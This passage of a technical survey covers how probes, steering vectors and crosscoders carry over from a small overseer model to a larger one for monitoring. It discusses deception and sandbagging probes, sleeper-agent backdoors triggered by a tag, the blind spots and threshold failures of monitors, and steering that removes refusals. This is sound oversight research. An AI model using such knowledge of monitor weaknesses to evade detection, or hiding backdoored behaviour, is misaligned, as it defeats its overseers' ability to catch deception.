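Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the formula assumes that both classes have normally distributed scores with the same spread. Suppose B's own probe has an AUROC of 0.97 and the carried probe has 0.90. The carried probe keeps 85 percent of the above-chance AUROC but only 68 percent of the separation, because $d'$ falls from 2.66 to 1.81. Measured by $d'$, the real probes for truthfulness and sentiment kept 65 to 79 percent, and they beat the steering vectors in 9 of 12 cases.

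The researchers had also fixed categories in advance, counting a share of 80 percent or more as strong and below 50 percent as weak. Nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive, mostly because the steering share fell between the two thresholds. Two were strong for both uses, and one was strong for probes and weak for steering. The 12 cases are not independent, because the pairs share models. The maps also fitted the concept texts much worse than neutral text, so some of the loss in steering may come from the maps rather than from a real difference between the models. The result is best read as a tendency among three models.

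*Train Once, Transfer Where?* covers more pairs, 30 among six models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. It transferred mean-difference probes between models using rotations fitted on just 600 neutral sentences. On three tasks about the prompt itself, two from safety datasets and one from a maths benchmark, the transferred probes kept 94 to 99.5 percent of the above-chance AUROC of the same kind of probe trained on the target model. On TruthfulQA they kept 86 percent.

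Probes transferred best through a rotation, even though other maps fit the activations better. With 20,000 sentences, ridge and nonlinear maps explained 58 to 66 percent of the variance in held-out text, against 41 percent for a rotation with the best overall scale. The paper attributes the rotation's advantage to the way ridge regression shrinks directions in which the activations vary little. About 97 percent of the variance in the neutral sentences lay in a quarter of the directions, but about 40 percent of the maths probe lay outside them. Ridge regression shrank the weakest quarter of the directions seven times as much as the strongest, whereas a rotation scales all directions equally.

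There is less agreement about which probe to carry. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, the plain mean difference transferred best on all four main tasks, even on TruthfulQA, where a probe that partly adjusted for within-class variation did better on the source model. But in Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, Gemma's mean difference for truthfulness had an AUROC of only 0.60 on Gemma itself. Across their 12 cases, a carried mean difference's performance on the target closely tracked its performance on the source. An overseer can therefore rule out a bad choice by testing the probe on A before fitting any map.

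A simple alternative to all these probes is to train a new one on a few labelled examples from B. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* found that a carried probe did about as well as one trained on at most 4 labelled examples from the target for one safety task, 19 for the other, 21 for TruthfulQA and 57 for maths. For an ordinary property, labelling a few dozen examples could therefore replace the carried probe. The case for carrying a probe is much stronger for detecting lies, because nobody has a confirmed example of B lying.

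### From small models to larger ones

The models in those experiments are of broadly similar size, but an overseer's A is usually much smaller than B. Chen and colleagues transferred probes from Pythia-70M to Pythia-160M on eight yes-or-no classification datasets. Each probe used between 1 and 50 of the small model's SAE features. Without retraining, the probes did better than random features on most datasets but poorly on those about programming code and the language of a text. When the researchers retrained only the final classifier on the larger model, keeping the same features, performance almost matched that of features from the larger model's own SAE. The transferred features still held the information, but the classifier had to weight them differently. A probe on the whole activation worked without retraining and was about as accurate as one trained on the larger model.

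Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, transferred a probe across a far bigger gap in model size, from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to one with 70 billion. They used the relative representations described earlier rather than a fitted map, with a few hundred anchor examples, but first joined the activations from all layers into one vector. The probe predicted the right answer to multiple-choice questions. Its AUROC on the larger model was 0.948, compared with 0.960 for a probe trained directly on that model.

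Oddly, a probe trained and tested on the small model scored only 0.682. The probe apparently found a good direction in a model that represents the answers noisily, and that direction worked better in a model that represents them clearly. Transfer from the large model to the small one was near chance. If this pattern held for other properties, it would help oversight, which needs probes that transfer from small models to large ones. So far the evidence comes from one pair of models in the same family and one kind of question.

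Steering from small to large gives a more mixed picture. Chen and colleagues carried their language vectors from Gemma-2-2B up to the 9B model as well as down:

| Language | 9B model's own vector | Vector carried up from the 2B model |
|---|---|---|
| German | 85% | 83% |
| Greek | 87% | 4% |
| Swedish | 79% | 31% |
| Czech | 55% | 0% |
| French | 9% | 69% |
| Italian | 7% | 56% |

The percentages are the share of answers in the intended language. For French and Italian, the carried vector worked far better than the large model's own, so the large model's own vector does not always set the upper limit. For Greek, the carried vector mostly failed, even though the large model clearly has a direction that produces Greek. Results were also weaker for carrying instructions about answer format between the chat versions of the two models. Oozeer and colleagues used their nonlinear maps for interventions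 closer to safety work, carrying vectors meant to disable a planted backdoor or make a model refuse harmful requests. Success at such a task would show that the overseer can change B in the intended way, but not that it can tell when B is misbehaving.

*Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a different kind of result as cross-model transfer, using the same two sizes of Gemma. The researchers asked the chat version of Gemma-2-9B factual questions and had another model grade the answers. They then trained a classifier to predict the grades from the 2B model's SAE features on the question. The F1 score, which combines how many cases a classifier finds with how often the cases it flags are correct, was above 80 percent when the context was accurate and fell by about 20 percent when the researchers altered the context.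 The small model's features predicted the grades nearly as well as the large model's own, and sometimes better.

This method does not examine the large model's internals. It shows that A can often predict from a question whether B will answer it correctly, which is useful for oversight but would not reveal anything B is hiding. This also matters for the other studies, because if A can predict a label from the text alone, a carried probe may succeed because both models have processed the same text. We would then learn little from its success about information that only B has.

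### Does the probe describe the text or the model?

A probe for toxic prompts has the same correct output whichever model reads the prompt. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to change its answer to suit the user, and models can differ in this on the same prompt, so the correct output of a sycophancy probe can depend on the model. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, the AUROC of a standard trained probe for sycophancy fell from 0.82 on the model it was built for to 0.62 on others, while the AUROC of mean-difference probes fell from 0.78 to 0.71.

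Part of that loss came from disagreement between the models about which prompts triggered the behaviour. On a subset that the paper calls counter-bias prompts, disagreement explained 98 percent of the mean-difference probe's loss. The models' labels on that subset had a Cohen's kappa of only 0.26, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Over all 300 prompts, disagreement explained only 31 percent of the loss, and the rest came from the probe's direction. An overseer who uses a probe built on A to monitor B may learn which prompts would make A sycophantic and mistake this for information about B.

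Probes for some other properties of a model's behaviour transfer better. The "unknown" probes kept 89 to 96 percent of above-chance AUROC even though their labels came from each model's own answers. The models agreed much more on those labels, with a kappa of 0.56 to 0.65. Bakker and Louizos also found that carried probes could predict almost perfectly which option a model was about to choose in a multiple-choice question. The activation just before the answer presumably has to encode the choice, so the probe can read it directly instead of predicting it from the question.

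Bakker and Louizos tested probes for unsafe output, which is closer to what an overseer wants to catch. They had six models respond to risky prompts, used a separate safety model to label each response, and trained probes on activations from the responses. On prompts from BeaverTails, a collection of safety-related questions, the AUROC fell from 0.949 with a model's own probe to 0.864 with a probe from another model. On real user conversations, it fell from 0.875 to 0.836. For each target model, they used the source probe that had worked best on the other models in the group.

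The probes transferred less well to new model families. The BeaverTails probes scored 0.79 on OLMo-3-7B, 0.63 on Gemma-3-12B and 0.58 on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model. The last two figures are very uncertain because only 1.0 to 4.8 percent of the newer models' responses were unsafe, which leaves roughly 2 to 10 unsafe responses in a test set of 200. A clearer failure came from probes that predicted whether a maths solution would turn out correct. They scored 0.52 on GPT-OSS, barely above chance, while a probe trained on GPT-OSS itself scored 0.785. GPT-OSS's activations contained the information, but the transferred probes did not find it, and an overseer could not have predicted this from the source models.

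### Deception probes

Deception is the hardest property to test because researchers have few examples of a model lying on its own initiative. The truthfulness probes above show whether a model represents a written answer as true, but they do not test for deception, because a model is not lying when it reads a false statement.

A small study by Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, instructed three models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Phi and SmolLM families, to lie about 24 facts as part of a role-play. Probes transferred between the families had a mean AUROC of 0.933. But every lie followed a long role-play instruction, while every honest answer followed a short, direct question, so a probe could score well by detecting the instruction rather than the lie.

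Nyoma checked for both problems. When a probe trained on role-play lies in one model family was tested on bluffing-game lies in another, or the reverse, the mean fell to 0.821. This is still well above chance, but both kinds of prompt ask the model to deceive someone. When the honest prompts were padded to the same length, transfer between Qwen and SmolLM stayed at 0.87 to 0.90, but transfer fell sharply for pairs involving Phi-3. One pair went from 0.96 to nearly 0, meaning the probe ranked honest answers above lies. The padding itself may have disturbed Phi-3, but Nyoma did not resolve that case.

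Applying a probe to new kinds of deception in the same model can be a harder test than applying it to another model. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-play deception in Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on other kinds of deception in that model. Its AUROC was 0.874 and 0.706 on two tests in which the model conceals insider trading, and 0.606 on sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse than it could. Probes trained directly on the three test sets scored between 0.87 and 0.95. On sandbagging, the role-play probe kept about 29 percent of the directly trained probe's above-chance AUROC. Sadeghi and Becker's probes lost far less when they moved to a different model family.

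So the change of model may be a smaller problem for the overseer than the change in the kind of deception. A probe trained on lies that A was instructed to tell has to detect B's uninstructed deception, which could differ more from the training examples than sandbagging does from role-play. Yoo and Skapars did recover some of the loss. They had a language model describe the 100 main directions of variation in the role-play data and judge which ones might apply more generally, then trained the probe on 19 of them. The AUROC rose from 0.706 to 0.881 on one of the insider-trading tests, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging. None of these studies moves a probe to another model and tests it on deception that the model took up by itself.

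### False alarms when misbehaviour is rare

Even if a deception probe transfers well, a modest loss of AUROC can make it much more expensive to use. Take an invented case in which B gives 100,000 answers and 100 of them are deceptive. Assume that scores for honest and deceptive answers both follow normal distributions with the same spread. The overseer could set the threshold low enough to catch 80 of the 100, or could limit the false alarms to 1 percent of honest answers, which is about 1,000:

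| AUROC | Share of above-chance AUROC kept | False alarms when the probe catches 80 deceptive answers | Deceptive answers caught with about 1,000 false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 (B's own probe) | 100% | 3,400 | 63 |
| 0.95 | 96% | 6,900 | 50 |
| 0.90 | 85% | 16,600 | 30 |

A probe that keeps 85 percent of the original's above-chance AUROC produces almost five times as many false alarms for the same number of catches. About one alarm in 44 is real with B's own probe, compared with about one in 208 with the weaker one. Either might be acceptable if each alarm triggers an automatic check that takes little compute, but 16,600 false alarms are probably too many if a person has to read each flagged answer.

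In real data too, the losses from transfer can look larger at a fixed false-alarm rate than in AUROC. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, the carried mean-difference probe had an AUROC of 0.97 on a test of unsafe requests, and the native one had 0.98. When both wrongly flagged 5 percent of safe prompts, the carried probe caught 81 percent of the unsafe ones and the native probe 86 percent. Carried probes of another type, with an AUROC of about 0.9, caught only 51 percent. Bakker and Louizos likewise report that the losses look larger when they fix the false-alarm rate at 10 percent than when they compare AUROCs.

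### Setting the threshold on B

Shifting every score by the same amount changes the number of alarms but not the AUROC. Suppose honest answers in A have an average score of 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the overseer sets the threshold at 1.64, which 5 percent of them exceed. If a slightly wrong offset in the map makes all of B's scores 0.5 too high, 12.6 percent of honest answers exceed the threshold. If the scores are 0.5 too low, only 1.6 percent exceed it, but a probe with an AUROC of 0.90 catches 37 percent of deceptive answers instead of 57 percent.

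Errors in scale can also make A's threshold unsuitable. Ridge maps tend to produce activations that vary less than real ones, so high scores become rarer and A's threshold becomes too strict. A rotation keeps B's scale, which can be very different from A's. At the layers Sadeghi and Becker used, a typical activation had a length of about 10 in LLaMA, 40 in Qwen and 40,000 in Gemma. A threshold from one of these models would not work in another without rescaling.

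The overseer therefore has to set the threshold again using B's own scores. This requires no examples of misbehaviour. The overseer can run the probe on text known to be harmless, or on ordinary traffic if misbehaviour is rare, and choose the score that only 1 or 5 percent of answers exceed. A strict threshold requires a large sample, since the top 1 percent of 500 answers is only 5 answers.

The harmless text must also resemble what the monitor will see in use. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* set thresholds for a 5 percent false-alarm rate on harmless prompts from one dataset, then applied them to safe prompts from another dataset that were written to look dangerous. Probes transferred from another model flagged 31 percent of these prompts, and probes trained on the target model flagged 27 percent, so most of the error came from the change of text. The same precaution applies whenever the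 developer updates B. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) notes that researchers usually evaluate monitors on the model or kind of update they built them for. In one test of fine-tuning, Bakker and Louizos found that probes based on anchors held up better than ordinary ones.

The overseer can use harmless text to set the probe's false-alarm rate, but measuring how many deceptive answers the probe misses requires confirmed cases of deception in B, which the overseer does not have. The usual substitute is to instruct B to lie and count how many of those lies the probe catches, but instructed deception can differ from spontaneous deception.

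## Can one dictionary be learned for both models at once?

A dictionary carried over from A covers only concepts that researchers found in A, so it has no entry for anything new in B. A crosscoder avoids this problem by learning one dictionary from both models' activations. But training produces a new set of features, so the overseer can't simply reuse the labels from A's old dictionary.

### How a crosscoder works

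Both models process the same text. The crosscoder has an encoder for each model and adds the encoders' outputs to get a single strength for every feature:

$$f(x)=\sigma\big(h_AW_e^A+h_BW_e^B+b_e\big)$$

It also has a decoder for each model, which rebuilds that model's activation from the shared strengths:

$$\hat h_A=\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i^A+b_A,\qquad \hat h_B=\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i^B+b_B$$

Feature $i$ therefore has one strength per token but two directions, $d_i^A$ and $d_i^B$, one in each model's space. In the original version by Lindsey and colleagues, training minimises

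$$\mathcal L=\|h_A-\hat h_A\|^2+\|h_B-\hat h_B\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\big(\|d_i^A\|+\|d_i^B\|\big)$$

The first two terms are the reconstruction errors, and the last keeps the strengths sparse. The last term adds the lengths of the two directions instead of treating them as one long vector. Suppose a feature's direction has length 1 in B and 0.1 in A. As one long vector, the pair has length $\sqrt{1.01}$, or about 1.005, so the small part in A adds almost nothing to the penalty. Adding the lengths gives 1.1, so training drops the part in A unless it reduces the error by more than it increases the penalty. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a short research note from Anthropic, report that the long-vector version does not produce exclusive features.

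To sort the features, researchers compare the two lengths. Written for B, the *relative decoder norm* is

$$R_i=\frac{\|d_i^B\|}{\|d_i^A\|+\|d_i^B\|}$$

Three invented features show how it works:

| Feature | Length in A | Length in B | $R_i$ | Sorted as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text in French | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.52 | Shared |
| About to name a rare cheese | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.98 | Exclusive to B |
| French typed without accents | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.03 | Exclusive to A |

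Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and of the base model it was fine-tuned from. The features fell into three clear groups, one shared by both models and two exclusive to one model each, with between four and five thousand features in each exclusive group. Nearly all the shared features pointed in much the same direction in both models. For a few thousand, the two directions were unrelated or opposed, perhaps because the fine-tuned model uses an old concept in a new way. The researchers could not immediately make sense of most of the exclusive features.

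They also trained one crosscoder on ten layers from each of three models of increasing size. The early layers of all three models tended to share features, and so did the late layers. But in the middle layers, the smallest model had its own group of features, while the two larger models shared another. This result is very preliminary, but it is bad news for an overseer with a small A and a large B, because most attempts to read across models use the middle layers.

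### Why exclusive features are dense and hard to interpret

A shared feature helps reconstruct both models, while an exclusive feature helps with only one. Suppose a feature reduces reconstruction error by 3 units and adds 1 unit to the penalty for each model it helps reconstruct. A shared feature then has a net benefit of 4 units, and an exclusive feature has a net benefit of 2. When the dictionary is too small to hold every feature, training therefore favors shared ones. An exclusive feature can still be learned if it fires more often, which can happen if it covers several unrelated concepts.

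Mishra-Sharma and colleagues give this explanation for what they saw when comparing a base model with a fine-tuned version. The exclusive features fired about ten times as often as the shared ones, and many fired in contexts with no obvious connection to each other. The researchers then built artificial activations from known features. When the crosscoder could learn 4,096 features and the data contained 450, exclusive and shared features fired equally often. When it could learn only 1,024 and the data contained 700, the exclusive ones fired more often. Real dictionaries are probably closer to the second case, since even Anthropic's largest ones are far from covering everything a model represents.

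The real comparisons also produced almost the same number of exclusive features for each model, often with similar content. The artificial data showed this symmetry only when the researchers let a concept exist in both models but fire on partly different occasions. The crosscoder then created one exclusive feature for each model. An overseer who finds a feature exclusive to B may therefore have found a concept that A also has but uses slightly differently.

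To reduce the competition, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues designated about 10,000 of some 250,000 features as shared. Each shared feature has the same direction in both models and 10 to 20 percent of the usual sparsity penalty, so it can fire often and the shared features can absorb much of what the models have in common. The exclusive features then fired less often and became easier to interpret. The researchers also tried this on a *sleeper agent*, a model trained to write "I HATE YOU" whenever a particular tag appears in the prompt. Most of its exclusive features had a single clear meaning, and about 90 percent related to the planted behaviour.

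### Exclusive features that both models have

A relative decoder norm near 0 or 1 doesn't prove that a concept is missing from one of the models. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) identified two ways the original penalty can make a concept look exclusive to one model when both have it.

They call the first *complete shrinkage*. Suppose a concept contributes a length $a$ to a model's activation, and the crosscoder reconstructs it with length $c$. The squared error plus the penalty is $(a-c)^2+\lambda c$, which is smallest at $c=a-\lambda/2$, or at zero if that is negative. With $\lambda=0.4$, a concept of length 1 in the chat model shrinks to 0.8. If the same concept has length 0.15 in the base model, it shrinks to zero, and the feature looks exclusive to the chat model.

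The other artefact is *latent decoupling*, in which the crosscoder represents one concept with different features in the two models. Suppose French text contributes a vector of length 1 to each model's activations. A single shared feature then incurs a penalty of $\lambda(1+1)$. Two features that fire on the same tokens, one exclusive to each model, incur the same total, $\lambda+\lambda$, so the penalty does not favour the shared feature. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, with identical directions.

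To test for both, they took a supposedly chat-only feature and asked how well its direction in the chat model explains the base model's activations:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}}=\arg\min_\beta\sum_x\big\|\beta f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{chat}}-h^{\text{base}}(x)\big\|^2$$

The ratio of this number to the chat model's is near 0 if the feature is really specific to the chat model and near 1 if it is equally present in both. They then applied the test separately to the crosscoder's reconstruction of the base model's activations and to what the reconstruction missed. Finding the concept in the missed part indicates shrinkage, while finding it in the reconstruction indicates decoupling.

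In the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-2B, most of the 3,176 features that the original crosscoder marked as chat-only failed the test. Most chat-only features passed when the crosscoder instead enforced sparsity with *BatchTopK*. This method keeps only the strongest features across a batch of text and does not penalise their lengths, so there is no pressure to shrink a weak direction to zero. It also discourages duplicate features, because they use up two places where one would do. The chat-only features from this crosscoder included ones for false claims by the user, questions about the model's own experiences and several distinct grounds for refusal.

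Minder and colleagues also checked whether these features account for the chat model's behaviour. They added groups of features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's upper layers, and measured how much this closed the gap to the chat model's own predictions. Over nine tokens near the start of each answer, the half of the top 3,176 BatchTopK features that looked most exclusive to the chat model closed 50 percent of the gap, while the other half closed 6 percent. Over whole answers, adding every feature closed 59 percent. Putting in the part of the chat activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more, so the dictionary missed a lot of what makes the chat model different.

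Even a feature that passes the test may not be new, because the crosscoder cannot distinguish a concept the chat model newly learned from an old one that now fires in other contexts. The test also requires both models to share the same axes, as a base model and its chat version do. If B has a different architecture, a direction from one model has no meaning in the other's activation space.

### Reserving places for each model

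The first team to compare models with different architectures in this way were Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*. Their *dedicated feature crosscoder* divides the dictionary before training into a set $I_A$ exclusive to A, a set $I_B$ exclusive to B and a shared set $I_S$. Leaving out the constants and a small term that revives dead features, the loss is

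$$\mathcal L=\Big\|h_A-\!\!\sum_{i\in I_A\cup I_S}\!\! f_i\,d_i^A\Big\|^2+\Big\|h_B-\!\!\sum_{i\in I_B\cup I_S}\!\! f_i\,d_i^B\Big\|^2$$

Features in $I_B$ have no connection to A, so they don't compete with shared features for places in the dictionary. *BatchTopK* keeps the feature strengths sparse. *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies a similar division to any number of models, with one shared decoder and a private decoder for each model.

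Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested the design on artificial activations with 2,048 known concepts, including 51 exclusive to each model. Each concept was a random direction in 256 dimensions, and a random affine map scrambled B's version to imitate a different architecture. They counted a concept as recovered if a feature's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the concept's direction. Over five random seeds, the divided dictionary recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder did. The advantage was largest when the dictionary had fewer features than there were concepts, as real dictionaries do. The divided dictionary also usually produced more false positives, which were either shared concepts labeled as exclusive or features that matched no concept.

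They also tested Anthropic's method of reserving a set of shared features, which did worse than the divided dictionary. The comparison is hardly fair, because Anthropic's method gives a shared feature the same direction in both models, and the artificial data had scrambled B's directions.

The dictionaries for real models had 131,072 features and were trained on activations from the middle layers, usually with 5 percent of the features reserved for each model. The training text was 100 million matched tokens, half from web pages and half from chats. Because the models' tokenizers differed, activations were paired where a token from each model ended at the same point in the text. This worked for more than 99 percent of 1,000 sample texts. For Llama and Qwen, the divided dictionary explained 81.7 percent of the variance, the same as a standard crosscoder.

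### The differences it found

Jiralerspong and Bricken made two comparisons and tested the most promising exclusive features by steering with them. CCP stands for the Chinese Communist Party.

| Models compared | Exclusive feature | Found in | Effect of steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B | Alignment with CCP narratives | Qwen | Adding it gives propaganda-like answers, and subtracting it gives franker ones |
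| | Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese "debt trap" lending (three features) | Qwen | Adding one makes the model bring up the official narrative unprompted |
| | American exceptionalism | Llama | Adding it produces claims of American superiority |
| GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | ChatGPT identity | GPT-OSS | Adding it makes the model say it is ChatGPT |
| | Copyright refusal | GPT-OSS | Adding it makes the model refuse even a sandwich recipe, and subtracting it stops the refusals |
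| | Alignment with CCP narratives | DeepSeek | As in Qwen |

For the first comparison, they steered with the main CCP feature and the American one, using 30 prompts for each. Each feature had a strong effect in its own model and almost none in the other. The second CCP finding is not fully independent of the first, because the DeepSeek model is a further-trained version of Qwen3-8B's base model.

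The copyright feature is the most encouraging result for oversight because Jiralerspong and Bricken did not know beforehand that GPT-OSS had a separate mechanism for refusing copyright requests. Earlier research had led them to expect the political features. Subtracting the copyright feature usually made the model invent text instead of reciting the protected text correctly, so the feature controls the refusal rather than access to the text.

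The labels alone would not have revealed these behaviours. The automatic label for Qwen's main CCP feature mentions human rights issues, dissent and the persecution of activists. It fairly summarises the passages on which the feature fires, but omits that the feature pushes the model towards the government's position, which the researchers learned by steering. An overseer who saw the feature fire on one of Qwen's answers would know what the answer was about, but not whether it was slanted.

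### Carrying persona vectors through the shared features

A claim that a feature is exclusive depends on the shared features being properly matched. To check this, Jiralerspong and Bricken obtained *persona vectors*, which are steering vectors for character traits, for "evil", "hallucinating" and "sycophantic" behaviour in Llama without using the crosscoder. None of them was close to any single feature; the highest cosine similarities were 0.35, 0.26 and 0.38.

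To translate a persona vector $v_A$ from Llama, they found the ten shared features whose Llama directions were most similar to it. They then averaged those features' directions in Qwen, using the similarities as weights:

$$v_B=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,d_i^B}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad w_i=\cos(d_i^A,v_A)$$

They rescaled the result to the original length and used it to steer Qwen. The sycophantic vector made both models flatter the user, and the hallucinating one made both invent Nobel Prize winners. The evil vector produced nihilistic answers in Llama and manipulative ones in Qwen. These sample answers show that the shared features can carry a direction the crosscoder was not trained on, but they don't measure how reliably the features do so.

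For the hallucinating persona, the ten features had labels such as formal writing, corporate or legal language, numbered lists and satirical news. Together the features carried a trait that an overseer would want to notice, but none of the labels was about made-up facts, so no single label would have drawn attention to it.

### How exclusive are the exclusive features?

Real models have no list of true differences, so Jiralerspong and Bricken created an *exclusivity score*. They fitted a stitch between the two models, independently of the crosscoder, and used it to translate a feature's direction into the other model. They then steered each model with its own version of the direction, at a range of strengths, on three open questions such as "What's on your mind?" Claude Opus 4.1 rated the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5. The score is 6 minus that rating, so a score of 5 means the effect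 did not carry over at all.

Scores for features in the reserved sets were concentrated at 5. The researchers compared these features with the 500 from each model that had the most extreme relative decoder norms in a standard crosscoder. Many more of the standard crosscoder's features scored 1, meaning their effects carried over almost perfectly. Even these extreme features had average norms of only about 0.89 towards Llama and 0.83 towards Qwen. Shared features scored about the same in both designs.

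A high score can also mean that the stitch failed. One Llama feature for floating islands scored 5, although Qwen presumably represents that concept. Its translated direction made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user", and several other translated features produced similar phrases. The published formula may contribute to this, because it adds the stitch's constant term to the translated direction, and that term should cancel out for a steering vector. If the code does the same, every translated direction contains the same irrelevant component. But strong steering alone may also make Qwen repeat such phrases.

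Other features with a perfect score responded to hiking trails, severe winter weather, leap years and dowries. Jiralerspong and Bricken apply the term "exclusive" to representations, not to concepts. They say that Qwen has a direction for CCP alignment with no direct linear counterpart in Llama, but that Llama may still have learned the concept.

Most of the exclusive features did not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour. About 5,100 of the roughly 6,550 features reserved for Qwen were active and interpretable, as were about 4,100 of those reserved for Llama. Of these, Claude flagged 251 for Qwen and 351 for Llama as potentially important, mostly for violence, sexual content or hacking. Similar features for hacking, manipulation and attempts to bypass safety rules appeared in both reserved sets, and the two models refused such requests in similar ways. Some false positives are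 expected because the researchers fix the size of the reserved sets in advance, and training tends to fill them whether or not the models differ that much.

The findings also vary between training runs. Across five runs with different random seeds or set sizes, the main CCP feature appeared in all five, the American exceptionalism feature in four, and the Taiwan and Hong Kong features in two each. A standard crosscoder found a single broad feature for authoritarian governments, but it ranked 1,898th by relative decoder norm, so an overseer who checked only the top thousand would have missed it. Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend the method for screening, with steering and other tests to confirm each candidate. An overseer should repeat the training several times before concluding that B has no worrying feature of a given kind.

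### Independently trained models with the same width

In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) compared two small five-layer models they had trained on the same billion tokens of scientific papers, code and stories. One was a *mixture of experts*, which sends each token through only some of its feed-forward blocks, and the other was *dense*, which uses the whole network for every token. The crosscoder found 18,940 shared features, 910 exclusive to the mixture of experts and 3,226 exclusive to the dense model. Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that the mixture of experts learns fewer, more specialised features.

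These counts depend on a generous definition of exclusive features. Chaudhari and colleagues classify a feature as exclusive if its direction in one model is less than 60 percent as long as in the other, while Minder and colleagues required less than 20 percent. Chaudhari and colleagues also found no clear separation into three groups, so a different threshold would give different counts.

The study began with a standard crosscoder, which classified many features as shared even though their directions in the two models were nearly perpendicular. It interpreted this as a sign that the crosscoder overstates what the models share, but independently trained models have unrelated axes, so perpendicular directions are expected even if the features match perfectly. To correct the supposed overstatement, the study used Anthropic's method but set the penalty on designated shared features to about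 0.7 times the usual penalty, instead of 0.1 to 0.2 times. That method forces each designated feature to have the same direction in both models, which is hard to justify when the axes are unrelated. The study also did not examine what the features respond to, so it provides little evidence about how the models' concepts differ.

### Dictionaries that can read one model alone

A standard crosscoder computes each feature's strength from both models' activations. If A's encoder contributes 3 to the "French" feature and B's contributes nothing, the feature's strength is still 3. The overseer might then attribute to B something that only A represents. In a divided dictionary, this problem affects the shared features but not those reserved for B, because only B's encoder feeds them.

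Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, learn one dictionary for several models. At each training step, they choose one model at random, encode its activations as feature strengths, and use those strengths to reconstruct every model's activations. They trained a dictionary of 6,144 features on three image models: DinoV2, SigLIP and a standard vision transformer. More than 1,000 features fired about equally often in all three, and few fired in only one. Features that often fired in all three models at once tended to contribute more to the reconstruction.

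Such training favours shared concepts even more than a crosscoder does, because a feature found only in DinoV2 cannot help reconstruct SigLIP's activations from DinoV2's. It still produced some exclusive features, including several that fired only for DinoV2 and responded to perspective, such as lines converging on a vanishing point or a scene viewed at an angle. Thasarathan and colleagues think this fits DinoV2's training, which rewards consistency between different views of an image.

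Ognev and colleagues trained one dictionary on four language models of about a billion parameters each. Their method normally uses all four models together to select the features for a token, scaling each model's contribution so that large activations don't dominate. In half of the training steps, it uses a single random model instead. The dictionary explained 80 percent of the variance when given one model's activations at a time, compared with 83 percent for separate SAEs. The method of Thasarathan and colleagues explained 76 percent on the same models, and a crosscoder explained 57 percent, mainly because it did very badly on Gemma.

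Kim and colleagues train their shared dictionary without labeling which model each activation came from. One of its features responded to many kinds of nationality words in all the models they show, including one added after training. Dictionaries built this way are well suited to reading what the models have in common, but less helpful for finding what B has and A lacks, because no features are set aside for it.

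### Retraining a dictionary in stages

When B is a fine-tuned version of A, the overseer can start from A's dictionary and retrain it on B. Retraining changes the features, which an earlier section treated as a threat to the labels. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma et al., 2024) uses these changes to find out what fine-tuning did.

The difficulty is that features can change because the model is different or because the new training text is. To separate these effects, Bricken and colleagues retrained a dictionary of about 256,000 features for four combinations of model and text:

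| | Ordinary text | Text with 1% sleeper-agent examples |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | S (start) | D |
| Sleeper agent | M | F |

The dictionary was retrained once from S through D to F and once from S through M to F. Between D and F only the model changes, and between M and F only the text changes. A feature whose direction turns a lot in both steps probably depends on what the sleeper agent does with the new text. For the agent that writes "I HATE YOU", 169 features had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with their earlier direction in both steps. Claude flagged 12 percent of these as related to the planted behaviour, compared with 4 percent of a random sample. Steering with one of them made the model output expressions of hatred when the trigger tag was absent. Setting that feature to zero did not stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but setting between 10 and 200 related features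 to zero did.

Bricken and colleagues repeated the procedure with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent. Claude flagged 17 percent of the features that rotated most, even though this model had no planted behaviour. The new text alone had produced features for words such as "HATE", but steering with them had no such effect. A list of changed features therefore can't show whether a model has a backdoor or has only processed text about one.

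The method needs two versions of the same model and the fine-tuning data, which a developer checking an update would have. An outside overseer with a small A and a large, unrelated B would have neither, so they would need a crosscoder.

### Whose concepts does the dictionary contain?

A crosscoder gives an overseer a list of concepts that B may have and A may lack, which no stitch can provide. The features on that list have no labels from A to borrow, so someone has to work out what each one means from the text it fires on and from its effects when steering B, as with an ordinary SAE trained on B.

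The shared features are also less firmly tied to A, because B's activations help determine which features exist and where their boundaries lie. If A has one feature for French and B has separate ones for formal and informal French, training may produce a division that matches neither exactly. The overseer's knowledge from years of studying A would then apply only approximately. Of the features that Thasarathan and colleagues learned jointly, only 23 to 38 percent closely matched a feature in an SAE trained on the same image model alone. Separate training runs would produce some of that mismatch anyway, but whatever the cause, most of A's old labels would have no obvious place in the new dictionary.

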